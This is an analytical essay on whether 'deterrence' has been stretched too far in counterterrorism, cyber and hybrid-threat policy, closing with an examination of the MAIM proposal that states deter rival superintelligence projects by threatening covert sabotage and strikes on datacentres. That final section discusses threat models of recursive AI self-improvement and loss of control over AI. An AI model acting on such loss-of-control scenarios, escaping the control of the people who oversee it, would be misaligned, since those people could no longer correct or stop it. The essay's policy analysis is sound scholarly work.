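Wilner concedes in the volume edited by Ouellet and colleagues that delegitimization lies "well beyond the traditional scope of deterrence". He includes it because it still works through the opponent's choice and changes what the opponent expects to gain or lose.

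### Deterring an enemy in the middle of a war

Davis and Jenkins complained that the United States had nothing to offer al-Qaeda in return for restraint. Al-Qaeda's leaders could hardly expect the United States to stop hunting them if they stopped attacking. Wilner gives two replies in *Fencing in Warfare*. A state can threaten other people involved in terrorism, whom it is not trying to destroy. It can also practise *intra-war deterrence*, which means deterring an enemy from particular acts while continuing to fight him.

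States have done this to one another. Trager and Zagorcheva mention that Britain and Germany refrained from using chemical weapons against each other in the Second World War, apparently for fear of retaliation in kind. The American warning to Saddam is another example, since coalition forces were about to attack his army anyway. To make such a threat, the defender has to hold some punishment in reserve, because an enemy who is already suffering the worst has nothing more to fear from doing what the threat forbids.

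Israel's conflict with Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement, is the usual example involving a terrorist group. In 1996 Israel bombarded southern Lebanon in an operation called Grapes of Wrath. About 400,000 people fled, and the dead included 102 civilians sheltering in a United Nations compound. Trager and Zagorcheva think the operation failed as brute force, because Hezbollah fired rockets throughout it and kept attacking Israeli forces in Lebanon. But Wilner thinks that in the 1990s Israel partly succeeded in confining Hezbollah to military targets in Lebanon and along the border, and in keeping it from attacking civilians in Israel and Jews abroad.

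That arrangement broke down in 2006, when Hezbollah seized Israeli soldiers in a cross-border raid and Israel responded with a month of war. Hezbollah's leader, Hassan Nasrallah, said afterwards that he had not seen even a 1% chance of a war on that scale, and would not have ordered the raid if he had. Wilner takes this to mean that Israel had failed to make clear what would provoke it. But Nasrallah had to answer to a devastated country, so he had good reason to say he hadn't expected the war, whether or not it was true.

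A policy of this kind requires a government to tolerate some attacks to prevent worse ones. Trager and Zagorcheva also describe "temporary deterrence", in which a group puts off small attacks while it prepares a large one. They think this can give the defender more time to find the group and strike first.

### Sponsors, repeated defeats and resilience

Other writers changed who receives the threat. In *indirect deterrence*, a government puts pressure on a third party to restrain the attacker. Sin traces the idea to a 1998 proposal by the scholar Robert Harkavy and gives the example of the United States telling Iran that it will hold Iran responsible for any attack by Hezbollah on American interests. The method is useful when a government can't locate a group to retaliate against it but can locate its sponsor. Wilner points out that it works badly in places such as Somalia, where a weak government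 may be unable to control a group on its territory.

In *cumulative deterrence*, a state defeats a group repeatedly until the group learns from experience that attacking doesn't work. The idea comes largely from Israel, where the conflict has gone on for generations and a single lapse need not count as total failure. Kirchofer's *Managing Non-State Threats with Cumulative Deterrence-by-Denial* credits Israel with considerable but incomplete success in deterring terrorism, first by Fatah, the main faction of the Palestine Liberation Organization, and then by Hamas, but warns that Israel had not removed the threat. That warning carries more weight than the reported success since Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023, the deadliest in Israel's history.

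The most influential extension of denial was *resilience*, the ability to absorb an attack and recover. While guards make an attack less likely to succeed, resilience reduces what the attacker gains if it does. For example, a bomb meant to paralyse a city for a month could end up closing one station for a day. Davis and Jenkins had already recommended resilience in 2002. Osama bin Laden liked to recall how the Soviet Union had fallen apart after its war in Afghanistan, and he spoke of defeating the United States by damaging its economy. If that was his aim, a quick economic recovery would frustrate him. Strategic Command likewise counts the ability to keep the economy and the armed forces working after a major attack as a way of denying benefits.

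This fits the older definition of denial if the attacker knows about the preparations and cares about the damage they prevent. A hospital's backup generator, for example, saves lives whether or not an attacker knows about it, but it deters only someone who knows about it and wanted to black out the hospital.

### A survey of the new research

By 2010 there was enough of this work for Jeffrey Knopf, a political scientist at the Naval Postgraduate School, to review it as a "fourth wave" of deterrence research. The first wave came at the start of the Cold War, the second in the 1950s, when theorists took up game theory, and the third from the 1970s, when scholars began to test the theory against real crises. In *Terrorism and the Fourth Wave in Deterrence Research*, Knopf (2010) found surprising agreement that deterrence could help against terrorism, though nobody expected it to work every time.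 Indirect deterrence, denial and delegitimization had received the most attention. Writers disagreed most over threats to retaliate against the societies that terrorists claim to represent.

Knopf welcomed broadening the concept to include non-military pressure, and thought the proposals to use information and argument were especially innovative. But the fourth wave had produced many ideas about how deterrence might work and much less evidence that it did. He called for more empirical research to test the ideas and more attention to the trade-offs between them.

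Rascoff (2014), in *Counterterrorism and New Deterrence*, argued that American counterterrorism practice already reflected this "new deterrence". He wrote that lawyers and judges had hardly noticed, which left gaps between what security agencies were doing and the law that was supposed to govern it.

### Cyberattacks and hybrid threats

The word then spread to other dangers that were hard to deter in the old way, such as cyberattacks. A government may not know who is behind a cyberattack, and therefore whom to punish. Taddeo's *How to Deter in Cyberspace* says that conventional deterrence does not work there because cyberspace is global, anonymous and distributed. Davis and Jenkins had responded to a similar difficulty by looking for a different concept, but Taddeo thinks deterrence in cyberspace is possible and needs a new framework.

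*Hybrid threats* combine methods such as sabotage, disinformation and economic pressure, often stopping short of open war. The European Centre of Excellence for Countering Hybrid Threats, in Helsinki, has published much of the work on deterring them. Hybrid CoE (2020) described effective deterrence as a blend of resilience, crisis response and the ability to impose costs. This blend is appealing because a country facing steady, small-scale sabotage and disinformation can't answer every incident with a military threat.

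However, MCDC (2019), a multinational defence project, reasoned that if hybrid warfare is a coordinated use of familiar tactics, the existing tools of deterrence might not need fundamental revision.

Others saw the start of a fifth wave. Monaghan, in *Deterring hybrid threats*, expects society as a whole to do more of the deterring in future, and soldiers and governments to do less. Wilner, in the volume edited by Ouellet and colleagues, extends delegitimization to the spread of false information, and suggests starting with international norms about what is acceptable. He regards the constant expansion as a strength because it keeps deterrence from going stale.

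*Entanglement* means tying countries together, for instance through trade, so that an attacker would also harm itself. Hybrid CoE's *Turning strategy into praxis*, which draws lessons from tabletop exercises held between 2020 and 2023, warns against using entanglement on large, aggressive states that ignore international norms. It may work with smaller or more law-abiding states. The paper also warns that hostile states can exploit a country that relies too heavily on resilience and on avoiding escalation.

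In the table, a threat means a warning, in words or through visible preparations, that the defender will punish an attack or make it fail.

| Form | How it is supposed to work | Does a threat remain? |
|---|---|---|
| Threatening political goals | The defender will set back the group's cause if it takes a forbidden step | Yes |
| Punishing early steps | Financiers and recruiters fear punishment before an attack is ready | Yes |
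| Indirect deterrence | A sponsor or host restrains the group to protect itself | Yes, against the sponsor or host |
| Intra-war deterrence | The defender will fight harder if the enemy crosses a line | Yes |
| Cumulative deterrence | Repeated defeats teach the group that attacks fail | Yes, though past defeats may convey it without words |
| Encouraging restraint | Holding back brings rewards or costs less | Not in itself, but planners combine it with threats |
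| Resilience | Quick recovery leaves the attacker with little gain | No threat of punishment; the attacker has to expect little gain |
| Delegitimization | Recruits reject the violence, or leaders fear losing support | The defender need not make one |
| Norms | Shared rules mark some conduct as unacceptable | Only if someone threatens to punish violations |
| Entanglement | An attack would damage ties that the attacker benefits from | Only if the defender threatens to cut those ties |

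### Integrated deterrence

American military planners had meanwhile been combining these tools under broader headings. The US Army Special Operations Command's *Comprehensive Deterrence White Paper* (2017) proposed "comprehensive deterrence", which would cover every stage from peace to war and involve the whole government and its partners.

In 2022 Lloyd Austin, President Joe Biden's defence secretary, made "integrated deterrence" a centrepiece of the National Defense Strategy. It meant coordinating the armed forces with "all instruments of U.S. national power" and with allies, in every region and at every level of conflict. Austin's aim was still quite close to the classic one, since he wanted rivals to see less net benefit in aggression than in restraint. Strategic Command's planners had used the same comparison in 2006. But diplomacy, sanctions, aid and almost anything else a government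 does could now contribute to deterrence.

Austin was concerned mainly with China and Russia, but Sin took the new strategy as a reason to reconsider how deterrence applies to terrorism. Sin valued the wider research because it broke terrorism into parts, such as recruitment, financing and planning, that a government could try to influence separately. He also asked anyone using the word "deterrence" to specify which part they meant to deter, by what means and with what result.

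President Donald Trump's second administration has put more emphasis on military strength. In its 2025 National Security Strategy, it made deterring a war over Taiwan a priority, mainly by keeping a military advantage. In its January 2026 National Defense Strategy, it planned to deter China by making defences along the chain of islands off the Chinese coast strong enough that an attack would fail. This is deterrence by denial, much as Glenn Snyder described it during the Cold War.

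## Has the word been stretched too far?

The planners behind the 2026 defence strategy and the writers who recommend resilience or trade ties all say they are practising deterrence. Whether that matters depends on what a word loses when people broaden its meaning. Political scientists have argued about this since 1970, mostly over words such as "democracy", and their answers apply fairly well to deterrence.

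### What it costs to widen a word

Sartori (1970), in *Concept Misformation in Comparative Politics*, distinguished a concept's *extension*, the things it covers, from its *intension*, the features something must have to qualify. A concept with more required features covers fewer things. Sartori borrowed an example from the sociologist Neil Smelser. "Civil service" is no use for studying a society without a modern state. "Administration" has fewer required features and covers more societies, and "staff" covers nearly all of them. A scholar who moves from "civil service" to "staff" loses detail but still knows exactly what she is studying.

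*Conceptual stretching* means applying a concept to new cases without giving up the features that defined it, so that it loses its meaning. The honest way to widen a concept is to drop some of those features and use a more general word. Sartori thought his colleagues stretched concepts because it was the easiest way to cover a growing number of countries with a Western vocabulary. Even "village" could mislead, because readers might assume that Indian villages were as close-knit as the ones they knew.

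For terrorism, an honest set of words could look like this, from the narrowest to the broadest.

| Word | What has to be true | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrence by punishment | An actor able to attack chooses not to, for fear of a cost the defender would impose afterwards | A financier afraid of prison |
| Deterrence | The same, except that the defender's guards or other defences can also be the reason | A bomber who turns back from a guarded gate |
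| Influence | The actor chooses not to attack because of anything the defender did | A militant who accepts a pardon and a job |
| Prevention | Something the defender did is the reason there was no attack | A plotter in jail |

Each row drops a requirement from the row before, and all four words stay precise. Davis and Jenkins used this method when they made deterrence one part of "influence". Saying that the militant with the new job was "deterred" would stretch the word, because readers would assume that a threat had put him off.

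Much of the widening since 2001 did not stretch the word in this sense. A government that threatens a terrorist group's sponsor, or warns an enemy in the middle of a war, is still making a threat and leaving the other side a choice. People used to think of deterring cyberattacks mainly through cyber retaliation. RUSI's *Rethinking cyber deterrence in a multipolar world* proposes using diplomatic, economic and military tools as well. This gives governments more ways to threaten but doesn't change what deterrence is.

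Sartori also argued that, however general a concept becomes, scholars must be able to say what it is *not*. He thought the "group theory" of politics, popular in the 1950s, had failed this test. Its followers had never said what would count as a non-group, so they found groups everywhere. A concept without boundaries, he wrote, "always applies by definition". Such a concept can still serve as a chapter heading, but nobody can test a claim that uses it. When "deterrence" is used in its widest senses, it is similarly hard to name a successful policy against terrorism that would not count.

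Even if every measure deters to some degree, the word still needs a boundary. Sartori argued that researchers have to know what they are measuring before they can say how much of it there is. A policy's score of seven out of ten for deterrence means very little if the points could have come from fear, a lack of money or religious persuasion.

### Cases with only a family resemblance

Collier and Mahon (1993), in *Conceptual "Stretching" Revisited*, accepted most of this but warned against applying it too strictly. Some useful categories have no single feature that all their members share, just as relatives can look alike without all having the same nose. In their hypothetical example, each of six cases lacks a different one of six features. Any two cases share four features, so they plainly belong together. But a researcher who starts with one case and drops whatever feature the next one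 lacks will have no features left by the sixth, and will abandon a useful category.

This is probably the best theoretical defence of the wider meaning of deterrence. A guard may never make a verbal threat and a resilient city punishes nobody, but both have much in common with a nuclear warning.

Collier and Mahon, though, require the researcher to explain how the features are related and why that justifies keeping the category. Wilner's explanation is that all these measures work through the opponent's choice and what he expects to gain or lose. This is true and it connects the cases, but it doesn't establish where the category ends, since a shop's price cuts also work through its customers' choices and what they expect to gain.

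They also discussed categories with one central case and several partial ones. A "true" democracy might have broad participation, limits on state power and, on some accounts, a degree of economic equality. Scholars call a country with competitive elections and little else an "electoral democracy", and the adjective shows that some features of the central case are missing. Other adjectives show an extra feature, as in "bureaucratic authoritarianism", a particular kind of authoritarianism.

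Some labels for deterrence add a feature to the concept and others remove one, and readers can't easily tell which is which. "Intra-war deterrence" has all the usual features but takes place during a war. "Deterrence by delegitimization" may lack a threat from the defender, much as "electoral democracy" lacks some features of full democracy. "Integrated deterrence" includes some diplomacy and aid that involve no threat, although its name suggests deterrence with something added.

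### Complaints from people who work on security

Rühle (2020), in *In Defense of Deterrence*, complained that the new research on hybrid threats stretched deterrence "beyond recognition". He ran NATO's section on hybrid challenges but was giving his own views. He accepted in principle that deterrence can extend beyond military affairs, since parents and criminal courts practise it too, but he saw practical problems. He argued that a list of sanctions and expulsions is not yet a threat, because a government may decide that carrying them out would hurt it more than the original offence did. This is especially likely in trade or cyberspace, where the two sides are closely entangled.

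He also objected that people now expected too much of deterrence. If it is supposed to prevent every cut cable, false news story and hacked phone, it will certainly fail somewhere. He preferred to treat resilience mostly as a separate idea, because it assumes that attacks will happen. He expected the field to become more realistic, and noted that researchers had begun to write about particular countries and groups instead of a generic "hybrid actor".

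Rühle's worry that broad deterrence is bound to fail is compatible with Sartori's that a concept without limits always applies, because they concern different kinds of breadth. Expanding the list of acts that deterrence must prevent makes failure certain, while counting more influences as deterrence turns almost any act that doesn't happen into a success. A government that does both will always have some failures and some successes, and can cite whichever suits its argument.

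#### Nye and Harknett on cyberspace

In *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (2016/17), the political scientist Joseph Nye defended a broad definition of deterrence that added entanglement and norms to punishment and denial. He expected "purists" to accuse him of stretching the concept. He thought that whether to call all four deterrence was "mainly a semantic question", and that understanding what causes states to hold back mattered more.

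Nye had some Cold War precedent for defining deterrence broadly. In 1966 Thomas Schelling, one of the best-known deterrence theorists, defined it as preventing action "by fear of consequences", whatever their source. Snyder's 1961 definition included promises of reward, and he thought conscience or the prospect of losing moral standing might restrain an aggressor. So critics can't say the Cold War concept was always narrow. But Snyder also gave a narrower sense, the use of military threats to discourage military aggression, and this precedent doesn't make his broad definition easier to test.

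One of Nye's examples shows what the broad definition includes. In 2009 the Chinese army wanted the government to sell some of its huge dollar reserves in retaliation for American arms sales to Taiwan. The central bank objected that a sale would be very costly for China, and the government sided with the bank. China could have sold the dollars, and some officials wanted to, but in Nye's account the bank was worried about the cost of the sale itself, not about an American threat. Entanglement did restrain China, as Nye says, but it does not meet the fourth condition for deterrence, that the attacker holds back because of the defender's threats or defences.

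Richard Harknett, a political scientist who had advised US Cyber Command, replied to Nye in the same journal (Harknett and Nye 2017, *Correspondence*). His disagreement went beyond vocabulary. He said in C4ISRNET's *Meet the scholar challenging the cyber deterrence paradigm* (2017) that the goal of deterrence is fine, but the strategy doesn't suit cyberspace. Deterrence succeeds when adversaries don't act, and in cyberspace they act constantly. Nye's own article reports that the Pentagon alone counted more than 10 million attempted intrusions a day.

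Nye compares cyberattacks to crime, which governments deter imperfectly. One burglary doesn't mean that the law against burglary has failed. Nye seems right, since a fall from 10 million attempted attacks to 5 million could be a success for deterrence, but someone would still have to show that deterrence caused the fall. *Rethinking Cyber Deterrence*, an article prompted by the wars in Ukraine and Gaza, takes a middle position, accepting that cyber activities can have deterrent effects but calling for new terminology to describe them.

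#### Denial without deterrence

A NATO book review (2021) quotes Samuel Zilincik and Tim Sweijs's earlier view that "deterrence is no longer only about fear". They wanted to include persuasion, and suggested "dissuasion" as the name for the larger idea. *A Framework for Cross-Domain Strategies Against Hybrid Threats* (Sweijs, Zilincik and colleagues, 2021) has a section headed "Beyond Deterrence as a Catch-All Term".

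Two years later, Zilincik and Sweijs (2023), in *Beyond deterrence*, complained that "deterrence by denial" had become an umbrella term for measures with little in common. They proposed to separate denial from deterrence and define it as frustrating an adversary's military power, in which they include terrorist attacks. A defender can do this at four points:

- before the adversary has the means to attack, for instance by cutting off recruits or destroying weapons;
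- on the way to the target, for instance with airport controls;
- at the target itself, for instance with concrete barriers;
- after the damage, by recovering quickly or refusing to make concessions.

How denial affects the adversary's mind then becomes a separate question. Fear is one possible answer, but so are despondency, resignation and disappointment.

This is close to what Sartori recommended, because they dropped the requirement that anyone be persuaded and chose a word that doesn't imply persuasion. One example is Israel's periodic operations to wear down Hamas, which it calls "mowing the grass". Supporters say the operations bring temporary deterrence. Zilincik and Sweijs treat the operations as the elimination of capability, which leaves open whether Hamas was quiet afterwards because it was afraid or because it had fewer rockets.

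The boundaries between their categories are still unclear in places. For example, they distinguish denial from attacks on an adversary's leadership, but mention the targeted killing of terrorist leaders when discussing how to eliminate capability.

### A defence of the wider theory

Sin thinks the problem is how people apply the theory, not how broad it is. He asks governments to decide first whether they want to deter terrorism as a *tactic*, which means discouraging a particular kind of attack or choice of target, or as a *strategy*, which means getting a group to give up political violence altogether or never take it up. A missile strike may be enough to deter the tactic, but he thinks deterring the strategy usually requires incentives, with some hint of punishment for groups that refuse them.

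The distinction is useful because a strike can have several purposes. A state that kills a terrorist may want to weaken his group, warn it away from certain targets, push it towards politics or frighten other groups. Outside observers can't tell which from the strike alone. If the government says beforehand whose behaviour it expects to change, and how, others can check whether that change happened.

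Sin also insists that eliminating terrorists is never the goal of deterrence, so a strike that kills its target has not yet succeeded as deterrence. Many writers on targeted killing ignore this difference between eliminating and deterring, and Sin himself blurs it when he gives an example of deterring terrorism as a tactic. If a state kills a group's bomb-maker, he writes, the group may switch from bombs to guns. But a group that stops bombing because nobody in it knows how to make a bomb has lost the means rather than been persuaded to stop. Sin's definition creates this problem by counting a reduction in the group's capability as a way to deter a tactic.

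His other example is better. If a state kills a hardline leader, the surviving leaders may consider a different strategy. They might do this because they are afraid of being next, which would be deterrence, or because the man who always argued for violence is gone. Under Sin's framework, the government has to specify the result it wants, but someone still has to find out why the survivors changed their strategy.

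Sin admits that a group might also give up terrorism and attack soldiers instead, which many definitions don't count as terrorism. His definition of deterring terrorism as a strategy covers both kinds of violence, so a government couldn't claim success if the group switched to attacking its army.

### Sorting five measures

The four conditions for deterrence are that the actor could have attacked, wanted to, chose not to, and made that choice because of the defender's threats or defences. These conditions apply to people's decisions, so the same measure can deter one person and have a quite different effect on another.

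| Measure | Who might be deterred | What else it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted killing | Survivors who are afraid of being next | Incapacitate the dead man and weaken his group, or provoke revenge |
| Delegitimization | A leader whom the defender threatens to discredit if he attacks | Change recruits' minds, or leave the group short of people |
| Amnesty | A fighter who stops because soldiers will keep hunting him if he refuses | Reward fighters for stopping, or help those who had already lost interest |
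| Resilience | An attacker who knows the target will recover and thinks the attack is no longer worthwhile | Limit the damage from attacks that happen anyway |
| Metal detectors | A hijacker who expects the detector to find his gun | Catch hijackers, or divert them to other kinds of attack |

Targeted killing can make it hard to tell whether someone has chosen to attack less. Suppose a commander who is afraid of drones stops using his phone and sleeps in a different house every night. He still wants to attack, but organising anything now takes him three times as long, so his group carries out fewer attacks. Incapacity seems the better description, because the drop in attacks is a side effect of his choice to hide, although someone could fairly reply that he could have accepted the risk and carried on. He would clearly be deterred if he gave up attacks because he thought he would then no longer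 be targeted.

With **delegitimization**, it is hard to decide who does the punishing. Imagine that a government pays to broadcast sermons against suicide bombing, and a terrorist leader cancels a bombing because he expects the public to turn against him. The public would punish him, but the government helped to create the public's attitude. It would be easier to call the result deterrence if the government had warned him that it would broadcast evidence of his crimes after any bombing. Sermons that are broadcast whatever he does are better described as influence. Zilincik and Sweijs emphasise that delegitimization also reduces the supply of recruits. A leader who can't find a bomber has not been deterred, even if every potential recruit freely chose to refuse.

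An **amnesty** can make an existing threat more effective, even though it removes a punishment. A threat works only if the person can escape it by stopping, and a fighter who is already wanted for murder may see no such escape until an amnesty offers one. Researchers could test whether the threat matters by checking whether more fighters surrender when the army is pursuing them closely. If just as many surrender when nobody is looking for them, the offer is probably enough on its own. An amnesty can also weaken general deterrence, since future attackers may expect another one.

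**Resilience** can fail to deter because the attacker doesn't know about it. The United States was resilient enough to recover from Pearl Harbor, but this didn't deter Japan. Nye suggests that Japan might have judged more accurately what it stood to gain and lose by attacking if it had understood how well the United States would recover.

**Metal detectors** are the easiest of the five to classify. A man who sees the detector and takes his pistol home could still have tried to walk through, so he was deterred. If he then bombs a bus, he was deterred from hijacking and displaced to bombing.

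The conditions are hardest to apply when someone has two sufficient reasons for stopping. Suppose a plotter has come to think that bombing is wrong and has also noticed the new guards, and either alone would have kept him at home. The usual test is what would have happened without the measure. He would still have stayed at home if either the guards or the change of heart had been absent, so the test gives the odd answer that neither stopped him. It seems fairest to say that he had both reasons and that the guards made no difference to the number of attacks.

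### Why a wider theory is harder to test

Breadth also makes evidence look stronger than it is. In the invented country with 4 attacks a year, changed intent, incapacity, deterrence or disruption could each cut the average to 1. Suppose an analyst thinks that exactly one of these has happened, or that nothing has changed, and gives each of the five possibilities a 20% chance. Then a year passes without an attack. The chance of such a year is 37% under any of the four changes and about 2% if nothing has changed. By Bayes' rule, the probability of deterrence in the strict sense is now

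(0.2 × 0.37) / (4 × 0.2 × 0.37 + 0.2 × 0.02) ≈ 0.25

| What the analyst counts as "deterrence" | Before the quiet year | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrence in the strict sense | 20% | 25% |
| Deterrence, incapacity or changed intent | 60% | 74% |
| Any of the four changes | 80% | 99% |

An analyst who uses the widest definition can say that deterrence is almost certainly working, but she knows no more than a colleague who uses the strict definition and puts the probability at 25%.

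The same thing can happen with real threats. People have warned of a "cyber-Pearl Harbor" since the 1990s, and in 2012 the American defence secretary, Leon Panetta, said attackers could shut down the power across much of the country. Nye noted that this had not happened and asked whether deterrence had worked. On his definition, it would have worked if possible attackers held back because they feared retaliation, doubted they could get through, depended on trade with the United States or respected a norm. Those are a large share of the reasons anyone might have for holding back. Nye recognises the problem, and says that crediting deterrence in a particular case requires carefully working out what would otherwise have happened and how each step led to the next. But researchers who do that will be testing whether trade or fear of retaliation restrained a particular government, and calling the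 result "deterrence" adds nothing to what they find.

Stretching the word also makes it harder to know which policy stopped the attacks. The research since 2001 has produced at least ten forms of deterrence. If a government uses all ten and attacks stop, any of 1,023 (2¹⁰ − 1) combinations might have been responsible, and the absence of attacks isn't enough to identify which. If an attack does happen, supporters of the theory can say that one of the ten was too weak, so neither result counts against the theory as a whole.

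Researchers can still test the policies one at a time. If a government posts guards in some cities but not others, or offers an amnesty for only six months, a good study may find an effect. But an effect from guards or an amnesty would not show that "integrated deterrence" works, because the term also covers eight or nine other policies that the study didn't test.

### "We need results, not tidy words"

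Policymakers may feel that these distinctions don't matter, because preventing a bombing saves the same lives whether the bomber was frightened, stopped believing in the cause or ran out of money. In The Strategist's *Deterrence in cyberspace*, Nye advises governments to concentrate on the most important attacks and to recognise the full range of mechanisms they can use. This is sensible, because measures often work together and a government that expects an attack next week shouldn't wait for scholars to agree on a definition. Collier and Mahon also warn that new technical terms may never catch on, however precise they are.

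The reply is weaker when the government has to decide what to do next. Suppose a country has had five quiet years while spending $90 million a year on guards and $10 million on helping former fighters find work. If the guards are deterring attackers, cutting them would probably bring the attacks back. If the fighters have lost interest in fighting, most of the $90 million is wasted. If the group lost its only bomb-maker, the money might be better spent stopping it from finding another. A minister who knows only that "deterrence is working", in the broad sense, cannot choose between these budgets. The TSA had a similar problem when auditors asked what its air marshals had achieved.

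Vague words can also affect what governments buy. In Defense One's *Six reasons the Pentagon should retire 'deterrence by denial'* (2023), Bryan Clark and Dan Patt of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, describe two uses of "denial" in arguments about Taiwan. The word seems to mean that American and allied forces would stop a Chinese invasion, but when critics say this may be impossible, supporters often reply that it means making China uncertain of success. Clark and Patt think these aims call for different forces. To stop an invasion, the Pentagon might plan to sink 350 ships in 72 hours, which requires a large number of missiles and is something China can prepare for. Less predictable forces would be better for creating uncertainty. Clark and Patt argue that the Pentagon builds its budgets around the first aim because it is easier to explain to Congress.

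They were promoting their own plan for the armed forces, and they wanted to replace denial with integrated deterrence, which is even vaguer. The Pentagon went back to denial in January 2026. But if they are right about the budgets, the confusion over one word has influenced which weapons the United States buys.

Officials who want to claim results without explaining anyone's motives can say that their policies *prevented* attacks, rather than *deterred* them. They would still have to show that the attacks would otherwise have happened, but they would not have to show that anybody was afraid.

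## Is threatening to sabotage rival AI projects deterrence?

Prevention and deterrence are especially easy to confuse in the best-known proposal for deterrence between AI powers, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) described a regime in which states hold back from bidding for AI dominance because rivals would sabotage the attempt. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded Scale AI. The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War situation in which either superpower could answer a nuclear attack by destroying the attacker.

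### How the threat is meant to work

Hendrycks and his co-authors worry about *superintelligence*, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. The only state to have it might develop new weapons faster than anyone could respond, and perhaps escape nuclear deterrence. It might also lose control of the AI, which would endanger everyone. Rivals therefore have reason to fear such a project whether or not the state keeps control of the AI.

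The forbidden act is an "aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance". The clearest example is an *intelligence recursion*, in which AI systems do AI research on their own and so build their successors. Running an ordinary chatbot service is supposed to remain acceptable.

Rivals would watch for a recursion by spying and hacking, and later perhaps by inspecting the datacentres where developers train and run AI models. If they found a recursion, they would first sabotage the training covertly, and could move on to open cyberattacks and then to physical attacks on the datacentres. A government that expected this response would not start, because it would conclude that rivals would wreck its project before it was finished.

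If a government able and willing to start a recursion decides against it because of the threat of sabotage, that meets all four conditions for deterrence. It would be deterrence by denial, because the sabotage would take away the gain. The threat can also include attacks on targets unrelated to AI. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that warns of the dangers of superintelligence, points out that such attacks would be deterrence by punishment.

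### Does the regime already exist?

Hendrycks and colleagues write in their abstract that MAIM "already describes the strategic picture AI superpowers find themselves in". In the summary that follows, they write that the world is "already approaching" something like MAD, and in the introduction that such deterrence "could emerge". In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, they expected MAIM to become the default regime as nations recognized the possibility. Only the abstract contains a claim about the present that can be checked now.

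In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney complained that they couldn't tell whether MAIM was a description or a recommendation. A comment defending the MAIM paper conceded that this "could have been clearer". According to the comment, the description is that states can watch and cripple rival AI projects and have reasons to, and the recommendation is that they preserve this vulnerability.

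That description is plausible. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) notes that security at most AI labs is lax, that the largest datacentres are hard to put underground, and that a powerful state could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. But vulnerability does not necessarily deter. Most countries could bomb a neighbour's dams, and the neighbour builds them anyway. Showing that MAIM already operates would require finding a government that held back because it expected sabotage.

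There is little sign of such deterrence. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, written in early 2026, Michael Mazarr of RAND observed that the United States and China were both investing very fast and that neither seemed to be thinking in these terms. He wrote that American officials assumed they were ahead and could stay there, while Chinese experts mostly saw a gradual competition in which putting AI to use mattered as much as having the best model. Abecassis asked why, apart from export controls, we don't already see threats or sabotage aimed at stopping AI progress.

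Hendrycks and Khoja report that most of the leading AI companies are planning for a recursion. They say this to show how serious the danger is, but it also counts against the claim that the regime already works, since these companies are openly planning the act it is supposed to forbid. Defenders could answer that a plan is not yet an attempt, and that governments will step in if a company makes one. That may be true, but then MAIM is a forecast of what governments will do rather than a description of a regime that already works.

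China's lack of a bid for dominance has other explanations. NIPP (2026), an American defence think tank, judged in July that China was behind in developing foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which most AI products depend, and in the hardware to run advanced AI. China could therefore be unable to make such a bid. NIPP also thought China would gain from slowing everyone else down while it caught up, so Chinese support for limits on AI would not be evidence of fear. Some Chinese leaders may not want to try. Delaney notes in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* that influential people in China seem more likely than those in the United States to doubt that today's kind of language model will lead to superintelligence.

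The strongest evidence against the claim would be a large recursion that rivals knew about and did nothing to stop. Government records in which leaders weighed cost, safety and chip supply but never mentioned sabotage would also count against it. It would be good evidence for the claim if a government shelved a recursion and revived it after moving its computers somewhere safe.

As evidence that a threat can work without specifying exactly what would trigger it, Hendrycks and Khoja note that American generals have indicated they might answer a very destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and that no cyberattack has taken down the US power grid. As with the earlier point about the absence of a "cyber-Pearl Harbor", it is hard to know why no such attack has happened.

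### Carrying out the threat

The wording of the proposal has changed. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a post that presented the paper, says that states "may preventively sabotage competing AI projects". The April 2025 version says that they "may threaten to sabotage" such projects "for deterrence". Sabotaging a project is disruption, while a threat leaves the other government a choice.

The same policy could have several different effects.

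| What happens | What to call it |
|---|---|
| A government never starts a recursion because it expects sabotage to ruin it | Deterrence by denial |
| It never starts because it fears attacks on its power grid or a wider war | Deterrence by punishment |
| Malware ruins its training run | Disruption |
| Missiles destroy the only datacentres large enough for the project | Disruption, and incapacitation for as long as it has no replacement |
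| It gives up after a first attack because it expects worse | Deterrence from continuing, after the threat had failed to stop it from starting |

MAIM can therefore be both deterrence and prevention, and a single attack may stop one project and frighten the next government out of trying.

In their reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja put more weight on sabotage, describing MAIM as "AI preemption" and comparing it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. The comparison is apt, but a state attacks a nuclear programme when its warnings have failed. They also say their proposals would turn a "default regime of unstructured preemption" into a more stable form of deterrence. On that account, prevention is the default, and governments would have to build deterrence. This position is easier to defend than the abstract's claim.

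Mazarr objects that MAIM reverses the logic of MAD. Nuclear deterrence was fairly stable because each side could retaliate even after being attacked, so neither could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM relies on a readiness to strike first. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that they meant the parallel with MAD mainly as a teaching aid and that their argument rests on the particular features of AI. They add that the threat works even if nobody can tell who carried out an attack. That is true of deterrence by denial, since a government that expects its project to fail doesn't need to know who would sabotage it.

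The victim does have to know there was an attack, though. If engineers mistake sabotage for a fault in their own software, they may lose months of work without learning to fear more sabotage. Perfectly secret sabotage can stop a project, but it can't discourage anyone from pursuing one, just as a hidden airport scanner can't discourage attackers.

Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that MAIM would be useful even against a state determined to build superintelligence. Attacks of growing severity would show that its rivals were serious and might steer it towards less risky methods. It would have to spend money on protection that it could have spent on research. If it refused to negotiate, others would have good evidence of its intentions. All of this could be worth having, but only the shift to less risky methods would be deterrence, and it would deter the state from using riskier methods, not from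 building superintelligence. The spending on protection would slow the project without deterring the state.

The defender in the comments went further and suggested that stealing a rival's model is arguably a maiming attack too, because it narrows the gap between the two states. The prospect of theft might discourage a state from seeking dominance, since a monopoly is worth less if spies can copy the model. But an actual theft leaves the victim's project running, so calling it "malfunction" stretches that word as well.

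### Would the threat be enough?

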